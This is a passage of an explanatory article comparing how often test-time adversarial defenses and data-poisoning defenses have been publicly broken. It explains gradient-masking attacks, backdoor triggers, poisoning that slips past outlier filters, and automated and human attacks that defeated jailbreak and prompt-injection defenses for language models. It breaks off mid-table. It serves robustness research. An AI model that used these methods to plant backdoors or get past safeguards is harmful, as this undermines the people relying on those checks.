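# Why fewer poisoning defenses than test-time adversarial defenses have been publicly broken

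## What counts as a broken defense, and what a count of breaks can show

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defenses against them. In training, an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model fits a collection of examples. *Data poisoning* adds or alters training examples so that the resulting model misbehaves. After training, the model is used on new inputs. A *test-time attack*, also known as evasion, changes one of these inputs so that the model gets it wrong.

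Researchers have published many defenses against both poisoning and test-time attacks. Others have since broken dozens of the test-time defenses, many of them in a few large studies between 2017 and 2020. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, writes in its taxonomy of attacks that test-time defenses have a history of being tested against weak attackers and then broken by stronger ones. The list of publicly broken poisoning defenses is shorter, but the count alone can't show whether these defenses are better or whether hardly anyone has tried to break them.

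### One classifier, four attacks

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, illustrates the different kinds of poisoning with an image classifier that distinguishes stop signs from speed-limit signs.

A test-time attacker slightly changes the pixels in a photograph of a stop sign until the classifier labels it "speed limit". A person still sees an ordinary stop sign. The altered photograph is an *adversarial example*, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines as an image x′ that is a small distance from the original image x and that the classifier gives a label other than the true one. One common distance, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. For pixel values from 0 to 1, a usual limit is 0.031, or 8 steps out of 256.

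A poisoning attacker works earlier, on the pictures the classifier learns from. *Indiscriminate poisoning* aims to lower accuracy on inputs in general. The added images shift the model's boundary between the two kinds of sign, so it starts to classify ordinary stop signs as speed limits. NIST points out that the owner will usually notice, because the standard performance figures drop.

*Targeted poisoning* is harder to spot. The attacker wants the model to misclassify one or a few chosen photographs of a stop sign and classify everything else correctly, and does not alter the chosen photographs.

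A *backdoor* is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. For example, an attacker might paste a small yellow square onto some of the training images and label them "speed limit". The trained classifier handles normal signs well, but it classifies a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. The attacker has to alter both the training data and the sign in the street, and NIST notes that no other attack in the literature requires control of both training data and test inputs.

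Poisoning attacks also differ in what they do to labels. A label-flip attack changes only the labels. A clean-label attack leaves the labels correct and slightly changes the images, so a person checking the training set finds stop signs labelled as stop signs.

### Claims and refutations

A testable claim for a test-time defense needs an accuracy, a limit on the changes, and a statement of what the attacker knows. Athalye and colleagues give a model: 90% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031, when the attacker has full access to the network. The underlying quantity is a worst case. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide for people who test defenses, write it as

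$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

A model f's robustness to test-time attacks is measured by its worst-case loss, averaged over images. For each image x with true label y, the worst case is the altered version x′ within distance ε that gives the highest loss L (a number that grows with the model's error). Testers usually can't compute this maximum exactly, so they search for it with attacks, and each attack gives only an upper limit on the defense's robustness. An attack may fail because the defense is strong or because the search was poor, but one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness.

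A *break* is a public demonstration that a defense fails within the conditions under which its designers said it would hold. Athalye and colleagues tested cascade adversarial training, which trains a model partly on adversarial examples made against an earlier model, and found that it kept 15% accuracy against changes of up to 0.015. They did not count it as broken, because its designers had claimed only 16%. Thermometer encoding, which recodes each pixel value as a string of ones and zeros, kept 30% accuracy against changes of up to 0.031 when combined with adversarial training. Although that is twice the accuracy against larger changes, thermometer encoding counts as broken because the claim was 80%. Accuracy does not have to reach zero for a defense to count as broken, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) say explicitly in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that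 reaching zero was not their goal.

The main measure of a backdoor defense is the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's intended answer. A hypothetical claim for the sign classifier might be that, with at most 1% of the training images poisoned, the model classifies at most 5% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits and stays above 95% accuracy on ordinary signs. To refute this claim, an attacker builds a training set with at most 1% poison, runs the whole defended training procedure on it, and shows a success rate far above 5%.

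A defense must also leave the model accurate on ordinary signs, because anyone can lower the attack's success rate by ruining the model. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, found that several defenses tested on ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photographs, removed the backdoor but also nearly all of the model's accuracy. Yet only about 48% of the papers from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences report accuracy on clean inputs. When a paper leaves that number out, it is hard to say exactly what a later attacker would have to disprove.

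Success rates for targeted poisoning are also hard to interpret because they are averages. An attack that works 10% of the time over randomly chosen photographs may have a small chance of working on each one, or may work every time on one photograph in ten. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, object that such averages hide the worst case, and show that a clean model alone is enough to predict which inputs are easy or hard to poison. A defense could therefore keep the average success rate low while leaving a particular stop sign easy to poison, and finding that stop sign would not disprove a claim about the average.

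### The attacker's permitted knowledge

A claim's *threat model* is its stated limits on what the attacker wants, knows and controls. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defense, because a claim without one is either impossible or trivial to refute. They also require attackers to stay within those limits. If designers claim robustness to changes of size 1.5 under one measure of distance, an attack that stays small under a different measure may be informative, but it does not break the defense. By the same reasoning, an attack that poisons 20% of a training set does not refute a claim of robustness to 1% poisoning.

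A poisoning threat model has to specify more than a test-time one. Cinà and colleagues ask whether the attacker knows the clean training data, the model, and the exact inputs to be misclassified, how much of the data the attacker can change, and whether the attacker controls the labels. They also distinguish between owners who train from scratch, owners who adapt a downloaded model, and owners who outsource all of the training to a firm, which may itself be the attacker. A designer can use any of these terms to reply that a successful attack fell outside the defense's claim.

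Carlini and colleagues insist that a defense be evaluated against an attacker who knows how it works. They take this from Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a cipher should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. A defender may still keep something secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a single fixed vector added to every output does not, because anyone can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

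An attacker who uses this knowledge mounts an *adaptive attack*, one designed for the particular defense. Suppose the owner of the sign classifier discards training images that look unlike the rest. An off-the-shelf poisoning attack may well fail, but an attacker who knows about the filter can place several poisoned images close to one another so that none looks like an outlier. Cinà and colleagues describe a published attack that works this way. Results against attacks designed for something else are therefore weak evidence that the defense works.

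Here, a serious public attack is one that people other than the defense's designers fit to the defense, carry out within its threat model, and publish. An adaptive attack by the designers themselves is not enough. Nearly all of the thirteen test-time defenses that Tramèr and colleagues defeated had come with adaptive tests by their own designers. Abad and colleagues report that about 58% of backdoor-defense papers consider an adaptive attacker, but given the test-time record, that is little reassurance.

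### Where poisoning defenses act

Test-time defenses all face an attacker who changes the input. But poisoning defenses can act at several stages between data collection and the final answer, and the stage determines what counts as a break.

*Filtering the data* comes earliest. The owner removes suspicious images before training, on the assumption that poison must differ somehow from ordinary data to have any effect.

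*Changing the training* limits how much a few images can affect the classifier, without altering the data. The owner might split the photographs into separate portions, train a small classifier on each, and combine their predictions by vote. An attacker then has to corrupt many portions to change the result.

*Inspecting or repairing the model* happens after training and before use. Some methods search for a small pattern that makes the model classify almost any sign as a speed limit. Such a pattern is probably the trigger. The owner can then prune the network or retrain it on clean images. To break an inspection method, an attacker has to produce a model that passes inspection with a working backdoor.

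*Screening the inputs* takes place while the model is in use. One method overlays other pictures on the incoming photograph and checks whether the model's answer changes. An answer that stays the same suggests a trigger, which tends to override everything else in the image. Screening cannot help against indiscriminate poisoning, where the attacker does not alter the inputs to the deployed model.

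In the papers Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% of defenses act after training and 33% act during it. Defenses that act only on the data before training are rare.

A *certified defense* comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the prediction. The voting scheme can provide such a proof if each image goes into exactly one portion. A single poisoned image can then corrupt at most one vote, so a large enough majority is safe from any attack within the limit. The guarantee can fail only if the proof contains a mistake or the software doesn't match it. Athalye and colleagues left two test-time defenses out of their study because those defenses came with proofs, and a fair count of breaks should also keep certified defenses separate.

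### What the total is made of

Three quantities determine how many published breaks there are:

published breaks = N × s × f

N is the number of published defenses, s is the share of them that have received a serious public attack, and f, the *conditional break rate*, is the share of those attacked defenses that failed. The equation holds by definition, as long as each defense is counted once no matter how many people break it.

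The numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented case | N | s | f | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time defenses | 200 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 36 |
| Poisoning defenses, if neglected | 200 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 8 |
| Poisoning defenses, if strong | 200 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 8 |

Both poisoning rows show eight broken defenses, but the situations are very different. In the neglected case, people attacked ten defenses and broke eight. Nobody has attacked the other 190, and if they break at the same rate, about 152 of them would fall too. In the strong case, people attacked forty defenses and broke eight, while thirty-two held. Someone choosing a defense for the sign classifier would want to know which row is true, but couldn't tell from the number of breaks alone.

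Counts of software vulnerabilities have the same problem. The opinion piece *Stop Using Vulnerability Counts to Measure Software Security*, in Communications of the ACM, compares them to mice caught in a trap. Catching a mouse proves that the house had at least one, but an empty trap may mean either that there are no mice or that the bait was wrong.

It is hard to estimate f because attackers choose their targets. If they pick defenses that look weak, the estimate will be too high for the field as a whole. A *group re-evaluation*, a single study that attacks many published defenses and adapts the attack to each, can reduce this problem by fixing the list of defenses in advance. Athalye and colleagues took one conference's uncertified defenses that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that illustrated different ideas and reported on every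 one they initially selected.

Unpublished failed attacks also distort the figures. In the strong case above, forty defenses were attacked and eight were broken. If the thirty-two failed attacks are never published, the public record contains only eight attacks, all successful. That gives s = 0.04 and f = 1.00, which makes a robust, well-tested field look fragile and neglected.

The list of broken poisoning defenses could be shorter because fewer defenses have been published, a smaller share have been tested, or a smaller share of those tested have been reported broken. A shortage of published defenses is not a promising explanation, since Abad and colleagues found 183 papers on backdoor defenses, almost all from nine conferences. The extra computation needed for an attack is a better one, because an attacker generally has to retrain a model to try out a change to the training data. That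 would reduce testing, and it could also reduce the share reported broken if testers settle for a weak attack and report that the defense survived. Disputes over what an attacker may know and control mainly affect the share reported broken, because a success outside the threat model does not count, though the prospect of a dispute may also discourage testing. Weak incentives to publish breaks reduce testing, as does the lack of one large re-evaluation, which would subject many defenses to a serious attack at once. If poisoning defenses really are sturdier, a smaller share of those tested would break, and this is the only explanation that would make the short list good news for defenders.

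The count may also be wrong. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) present a new poisoning attack and report that it survived eleven defenses that work on the training data, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. Counting only papers written to re-test old defenses would add no breaks from this paper, while counting every defeated defense might add as many as eleven, but only after checking that each was a published defense whose designers had claimed to stop this kind of poison.

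## How test-time defenses were broken in groups

Most of the known breaks of test-time defenses come from four studies, published in 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2022, each of which attacked between nine and thirteen defenses. All four relied on the same basic method. Someone who has a copy of an image classifier can compute the *gradient* of its loss, a list with one number per pixel that gives how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, trims the changes so that they stay within the limit, and repeats. The usual name for this is *projected gradient descent*. For an ℓ∞ limit, one step is

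$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(f(x_i), y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and Proj does the trimming. An undefended classifier typically ends up with an accuracy near zero. Many defenses appeared to stop the method, but often they had only spoiled the gradient, or learned to recognize the particular images that standard attacks produce.

### Ten detectors

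By 2017 most attempts to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, and researchers had begun trying to detect and reject these examples instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten methods proposed in the first seven papers on such detection.

Carlini and Wagner began with an attacker who doesn't know a detector exists and runs a strong attack on the classifier. Any detector should pass this test, but six of the ten did much worse than their designers believed, because the designers had tested them on weak attacks. One detector, which examines the network's inner layers, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

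An attacker who knows the detector can do better by merging it with the classifier. Suppose the classifier gives label i the score Z_F(x)_i, and the detector gives the image a score Z_D(x) that is positive when the image looks adversarial. Carlini and Wagner added one more label, "adversarial", with the score

$$(Z_D(x)+1)\cdot\max_i Z_F(x)_i$$

This score exceeds all the others exactly when the detector flags an image. The attacker can therefore treat the classifier and detector as a single classifier and search for an image that it gives the desired ordinary label, since any such image also gets past the detector. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this worked every time against a detector that had caught 98% of attacks made without knowledge of it. The average distortion needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

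Another detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and attacked digits. The difference came from the dataset, MNIST, where the borders of natural digits are almost always black and standard attacks had put faint gray there. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, Carlini and Wagner found no difference.

The detector that held up best switches off random parts of the network, runs the image through many times, and rejects it if the answers vary. Attacking the merged classifier failed here, and the detector still caught 60% of attacks. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to their own loss function, whose parts differed so much in scale that gradient descent could not balance them. They replaced it with the summed loss over many fixed versions of the network, and 98% of attacks succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed five times more distortion than without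 the detector, but the changes were still invisible. They called this detector the only one of the ten not completely broken. If they had stopped after the first attempt, it would have been recorded as withstanding an adaptive attack by two experts.

Combining defenses did not help much either. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three defenses built from several weaker ones and found that these failed too.

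### Three ways to spoil a gradient

In the 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*. Adversarial examples still existed for these seven, but following the gradient no longer led to them. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly, using a different technique for each type of obfuscated gradient.

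A gradient is *shattered* when some step of the defense has no derivative, or a useless one. Suppose a defense puts a preprocessor g in front of an ordinary classifier f, so that the whole system computes f(g(x)). The preprocessor might compress the photograph or reduce the number of shades in it, in the hope of wiping out the attacker's changes. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y) = J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u L(f(u),y)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

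where J_g(x) is the table of derivatives that describes how each pixel coming out of g responds to each pixel going in. If g rounds pixel values, a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output as it was. So J_g(x) is zero almost everywhere, the whole gradient is zero, and projected gradient descent never moves.

Athalye and colleagues answered this with *backward pass differentiable approximation*, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real g when computing the classifier's output, but substitutes a smooth function for g when computing the gradient. A preprocessor has to leave the photograph recognizable, so g(x) is close to x, and the simplest substitute is the function that returns its input unchanged. J_g(x) then drops out:

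$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y) \approx \nabla_u L(f(u),y)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

In practice the attacker passes the photograph through g, computes the gradient of f at the result, and applies it to the original photograph.

Suppose g rounds pixel values to the nearest tenth, and an attacker can change a pixel of 0.52 by at most 0.031. The classifier f receives 0.5. Raising the pixel to 0.521 doesn't change that, so the true gradient is zero. But the loss of f rises with brightness at 0.5, and an attacker using BPDA follows that slope, raising the pixel in steps of 0.01 until it reaches the limit at 0.551, which g rounds to 0.6. The classifier's input has now changed by 0.1, about three times what the attacker was allowed to change. Pixels that start far from a rounding threshold won't round to a new value, but a photograph has thousands of pixels and some of them will be close.

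The substitute gradient is only approximate, so the attacker often needs more steps. The attacker must still use the real g to compute the output, because Athalye and colleagues found that replacing it in both the forward and backward passes worked far less well or not at all.

They used a smooth ramp as the substitute for thermometer encoding, whose ones and zeros have no useful derivative. Without adversarial training, the encoding had kept 50% accuracy under its designers' own attack, and BPDA reduced that to 0%. The designers could have seen a warning in their own results for the version with adversarial training. Adversarial examples made for a different model lowered its accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access to the defense, which should have been stronger, lowered it only to 80%.

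Gradients are *stochastic* when the defense makes random choices. One ImageNet defense resizes each photograph to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and pads it at random to 331. A change that fools the classifier at one size and position may fail at the next, so a gradient computed from a single draw is a poor guide. The remedy is to average over many draws, a technique called *expectation over transformation*:

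$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_k(x))$$

Here each t_k is one random resizing and padding. The designers had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack on an image as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong all ten times.

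Breaking some defenses requires both techniques. Image quilting, for instance, rebuilds a photograph from small patches of clean photographs, a process that involves random choices and has no usable derivative. Averaging over the random choices while using BPDA was enough to break it, although its designers had thought it particularly important that the attacker could not see those choices.

The remaining problem is a gradient that *vanishes or explodes* when a defense runs a long loop before classifying, because the chain rule multiplies one factor for every pass. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to less than 0.00003. Athalye and colleagues avoid the loop by *reparameterization*. They write the image as x = h(z), choosing h so that the preprocessor g leaves h(z) unchanged, g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker then searches over z and needs only the gradient of f(h(z)), where f is the classifier.

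Defense-GAN shows how this works and where it can fall short. It uses a generator, a network trained to draw digits, to replace each incoming image with the nearest digit the generator can draw. The attacker looks for a generator input, z, that produces a digit that looks like the original image but gets the wrong label. A perfect version of the defense would pass this digit on unchanged and have 0% accuracy. The real version owes its robustness to an imperfect search for the nearest digit, which shifts the image slightly and often spoils the attack. Athalye and colleagues fell back on BPDA and succeeded 45% of the time, which is why this break is the partial one.

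| Defense | Images | Accuracy under attack, as its designers reported | Accuracy under the 2018 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which moves an image toward more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Input transformations such as quilting | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

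One of the seven may not belong in the count. It is a statistic for characterizing adversarial examples, and its designers told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defense, though they had argued that it was hard to evade. Without it, six of eight defenses failed, which is nearly the same proportion.

### What survived, and a checklist that did not

The two survivors were both forms of *adversarial training*. In the version by Madry and colleagues, the training procedure attacks the current model at every step and trains it on the resulting images:

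$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum in adversarial training is the worst case a tester looks for, so the model trains against the attack it will later face. On CIFAR-10, the model kept 47% accuracy against changes of up to 0.031. The attacks therefore often succeeded, but their success did not contradict the designers' claims.

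*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as still robust in tests, but also as hard to scale to large models, harmful to accuracy on ordinary inputs, and ineffective against kinds of change it was not trained on. Certified defenses based on adding random noise also still hold, though the changes they certify against are typically too small for a person to notice. After nine years of breaks, few defenses remain that don't require a substantial sacrifice.

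Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of an obfuscated gradient: single-step attacks beat multi-step ones, attacks without access to the model beat attacks with it, attacks with no limit on the changes succeed less than 100% of the time, random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, and allowing larger changes does not make attacks more successful. They warned that the list might be incomplete, but designers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defense was sound.

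*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample, a defense that injects noise into the network's weights and shows none of the five signs. On 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, an adversarially trained network without the noise kept 65.4% accuracy under projected gradient descent, and adding the noise appeared to raise this to 70.3%. When the attackers averaged over the noise, the defended network's accuracy was 62.7%, lower than that of the network without the noise.

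### Thirteen defenses whose designers had tried to break them

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses tested with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet when they attacked thirteen of the newer defenses, all from the three leading machine-learning conferences, they lowered the accuracy of every one below what its designers had claimed, which suggests that careless testing was not the whole problem.

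The attacks that broke these defenses used existing techniques. The designers' own attacks had usually lacked the right objective. *The Odds are Odd*, for example, is a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how much the classifier's scores move. It catches two faults common in standard attacks. Some stop as soon as the label flips, so a little noise flips it back, while others continue until the classifier is abnormally confident. The detector's designers had tried an attack that averages over the noise, which fixes only the first fault, and they reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks.

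Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image x_t from another class and altered the attacked image until its scores matched, by minimizing

$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

where z is the list of scores. Every altered image fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17%. After they averaged this new objective over the noise, the detector caught none, so it flagged adversarial images less often than ordinary ones.

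*k-Winners Take All* is designed to make the gradient useless. Each layer of the network keeps its k largest values and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which values are kept, so the loss jumps, and the gradient at a point describes only the small region between jumps. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues ran the standard attack for 400 steps, ten times as many as the designers, and found adversarial examples only by luck. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image at each step, which recovers the overall slope of the loss. This reduced accuracy to 0.16%, well below what adversarial training achieves on its own.

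Other defenses failed for almost accidental reasons. One ended with the operation log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y but makes the gradient unstable on a computer, and removing the operation broke the defense. A classifier built on random sampling mislabeled an unaltered image with a probability of 5% to 10%, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong.

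The designers of twelve of the thirteen defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth group did not reply. The sample was not random, however. When two defenses seemed likely to fail in the same way, Tramèr and colleagues kept only one, so the result is better evidence about a range of ideas than about the average published defense. Incentives help explain why designers test their own work too gently, and they matter for poisoning defenses as well.

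Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Yao and colleagues nevertheless built a tool in 2021 to assemble such attacks automatically, according to *Dashed Line Defense* (2026).

### Automated tests and a public leaderboard

A standard test did become possible for defenses with an intact gradient. In 2020 Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, which runs several attacks on a model and has no settings to adjust, so a designer cannot weaken the test by choosing bad ones. Many models that had looked reliable did much worse under it, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, then used AutoAttack to rank defenses. The leading entries that *RobustBlack* (2024) discusses mostly refine adversarial training, either by adding pre-training or by mixing a robust model with an ordinary one.

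The leaderboard is reliable partly because it restricts entry. It excludes models that have zero gradients, make random choices, or run an optimization while classifying, because AutoAttack can give misleading results for them. A high rank is therefore good evidence that an adversarially trained model is robust, but many of the more inventive defenses are never ranked.

Routine testing with AutoAttack may also have kept down the number of published breaks of test-time defenses, because a designer who runs it and sees accuracy collapse will probably not publish the defense.

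### Defenses that adapt while in use

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined nine defenses of a kind the leaderboard excludes in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. These defenses run an optimization on each incoming image, either to "purify" it before classification or to adjust the network to it. The designers had overestimated accuracy under attack in all nine cases. Croce and colleagues also tested the underlying classifier without the defense, which shows how much the defense contributes. The figures below cover five of the nine, on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255.

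| What the defense does | Accuracy reported | Accuracy measured | Classifier without the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes noise from the image with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Alters the image until two transformed copies get similar scores | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Raises the classifier's confidence in its own first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Sends the features through a stabilizing layer | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
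| Alters the image until a detector finds it normal | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |

Of the nine defenses, four made the classifier less robust and one had no effect. Three added 3 to 6 percentage points of robustness to classifiers that had almost none of their own. Only the noise-removing model in the first row added much, and it took 176 times as long to classify an image.

The defense that raises the classifier's confidence in the answer it already prefers could hardly have worked, because it doesn't change that answer. It only flattens the loss and hides the gradient, so Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs just the predicted label. With 10,000 queries per image, the attack reduced accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the defense.

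Several designers misinterpreted the output of AutoAttack, which returns the original image when the attack fails. They ran it on the plain classifier and tested the defended one on the resulting images. Because the plain classifier was already fairly robust, most of those images were unaltered, and the defended model classified them well. This mistake gave the stabilizing layer an accuracy of 60.9%, compared with 52.2% on images that had actually been altered.

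All nine defenses count as broken because they fell short of their claims, and most of them are useless to run. The models that contain them can still be useful, though. Three of the defenses in the table still have accuracies above 40%, which comes from the underlying adversarial training.

### Group breaks since 2023

Purification became more popular when diffusion models arrived, which generate pictures by removing noise in many small steps. A diffusion purifier adds noise to the image to drown out the attacker's changes, then removes it. Computing a gradient through all the steps takes a lot of memory, and BPDA works poorly over so many steps when it treats the purifier as returning its input unchanged. Yet *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) points out that most designers had treated BPDA as the strongest attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness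 of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) describes tests that computed the exact gradient, recalculating intermediate values to save memory, and averaged over the noise. Two well-known purifiers, DiffPure and GDMP, did worse in these tests than their designers had claimed.

In July 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues reported a stronger result in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They attacked a single diffusion purifier whose gradient is easy to compute, then tried the resulting images unchanged on eight other purifiers. On average, 80.4% of the attacks succeeded under a perturbation limit of 4/255, half the usual one. The attacker knew nothing about the target purifier, although the classifier behind it stayed the same. One attack may therefore now be enough to break a whole family of defenses. However, only five of the eight targets are published diffusion purifiers.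 The other three are old image-processing operations (two smoothing filters and JPEG compression), so the result adds fewer than eight defenses to the list of broken ones.

Another attack on purifiers, DiffBreak, is harder to count. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak reduced two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% accuracy. But DiffBreak limits how different the image looks by a perceptual measure, not the largest change to any pixel. Its success is a problem for anyone relying on these purifiers, but it does not refute a claim of robustness to limited pixel changes.

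Published breaks can contain errors too, and may need checking as much as published defenses do. In 2024 Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported near-zero robustness for a defense that combines predictions at several image resolutions. A reply, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), argues that their attack changed images by up to 20 times the permitted amount. When the limit was enforced, attacks still weakened the defense, but its accuracy stayed well above zero. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) warns that unverified implementations and unequal computing budgets are common in robustness tests, and introduces a benchmark that ranks attack programs.

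The largest recent group break was of defenses for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce forbidden content, and prompt injections, in which text from a third party redirects the model. Most of the twelve had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks, which came from automated searches and a contest with over 500 human participants, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. These are test-time attacks because they change only the input to a finished model, but they have no limit on pixel changes. The twelve defenses therefore belong in a broad count of broken test-time defenses, but not in a count limited to image classifiers.

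### The total and its denominator

The 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2022 studies tested 41 defenses for image classifiers and reported that 39 failed, a break rate of 95% among the defenses tested. That rate is probably too high for the field as a whole, because only the 2018 study tested every defense of one kind from a single conference, and it reported that seven of nine failed.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts "over thirty" broken peer-reviewed defenses. Some of the 39 were preprints or workshop papers, which helps explain the lower figure. But the sources cited for that figure do not include the 2018 study, so the count is better read as a minimum.

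*AutoAdvExBench* also provides a rare estimate of how many defenses there are. The researchers wanted a large collection of working defenses to test whether AI agents could break them unaided, and in 2025 the agents together broke 37% of the real-world ones. The researchers started with nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to the preprint server arXiv over ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial machine learning, and a language model reduced those to 1,652 that might propose a defense. The researchers then read through these by hand and kept 211 that were certainly defenses, came with public code, and differed from one another. Most of the code did not work after a few hours of effort, often because it depended on obsolete software or lacked instructions, which left 46 papers.

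None of these numbers is the exact denominator. The 1,652 papers include some that propose no defense, because the language model was set to include doubtful cases. The 211 leave out every defense without code, although seven of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated had no code. The 211 also leave out dozens of variants of adversarial training that a tester would attack in the same way. Still, the two figures give a rough range, with the 41 tested defenses making up about 2.5% of 1,652 and about 19% of 211. Counting attacks published one at a time would raise both percentages somewhat. But although test-time defenses are the most heavily attacked in the field, the large majority have probably never faced a serious public attack by anyone other than their designers.

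## Which poisoning defenses have been broken by altered training data

In 2022 the published record of broken poisoning defenses consisted of four papers presenting adaptive attacks, according to a survey by Cinà and colleagues that covers more than 70 defenses for image models. The four papers report eleven defeats, but these involve only eight different defenses because some were broken in more than one paper. Of the eight, two guard against indiscriminate poisoning, six against backdoors, and none against targeted poisoning.

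Neural Cleanse, which searches a trained model for a small pattern that forces one answer, appears in three of the four rows. Activation Clustering, which looks for odd groups of training examples in the network's activations, appears in two. Convenience may partly explain this, since four of the eight broken defenses are among the six that the survey lists as part of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library, and an attacker could run those without writing any code for the defense. The table has no defenses from two of the six families that Cinà and colleagues describe, those that change the training procedure and those that repair a trained model.

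The eight can't be treated as a share (about 4%) of the 183 papers on backdoor defenses that Abad and colleagues found for 2018 to 2025, because the two counts cover different things. Two of the eight are not backdoor defenses, and 135 of the 183 papers appeared in 2023 or later, after Cinà and colleagues had made their table. Abad and colleagues also note that the full number of papers on backdoor defenses is significantly higher than 183.

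The survey's own list is a fairer denominator. Seven of the eight broken defenses are on it (the eighth protects a network traffic monitor), and they make up at most 10% of the list. The four large group studies covered somewhere between 2.5% and 19% of test-time defenses. There were fewer poisoning defenses to attack, but this comparison gives no sign that in 2022 they were much less likely to be attacked than test-time defenses. The comparison is loose because different people compiled the lists by different rules.

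One of the four papers in the table assumes an attacker who controls the training process, which is a much greater power than changing some of the data. Excluding that paper would remove only one defense from the list, Spectral Signatures, which was also broken by altered data soon afterward.

### Filters that look for outliers

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), the oldest and most thorough paper in the table, attacked five filters that remove suspicious examples before training. In its experiments, the defender scores every training example, discards the 5% of each class that look most unusual, and trains a linear classifier on the rest. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the input's features and picks one of two answers according to the sum's sign.

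The attacker wants to raise the error on ordinary test inputs and may add examples equal to at most 3% of the clean data. The attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, but not which filter the defender will use. Koh and colleagues therefore ran each attack against all five filters and judged it by its worst result.

| Filter | What it discards | How the poison gets past |
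|---|---|---|
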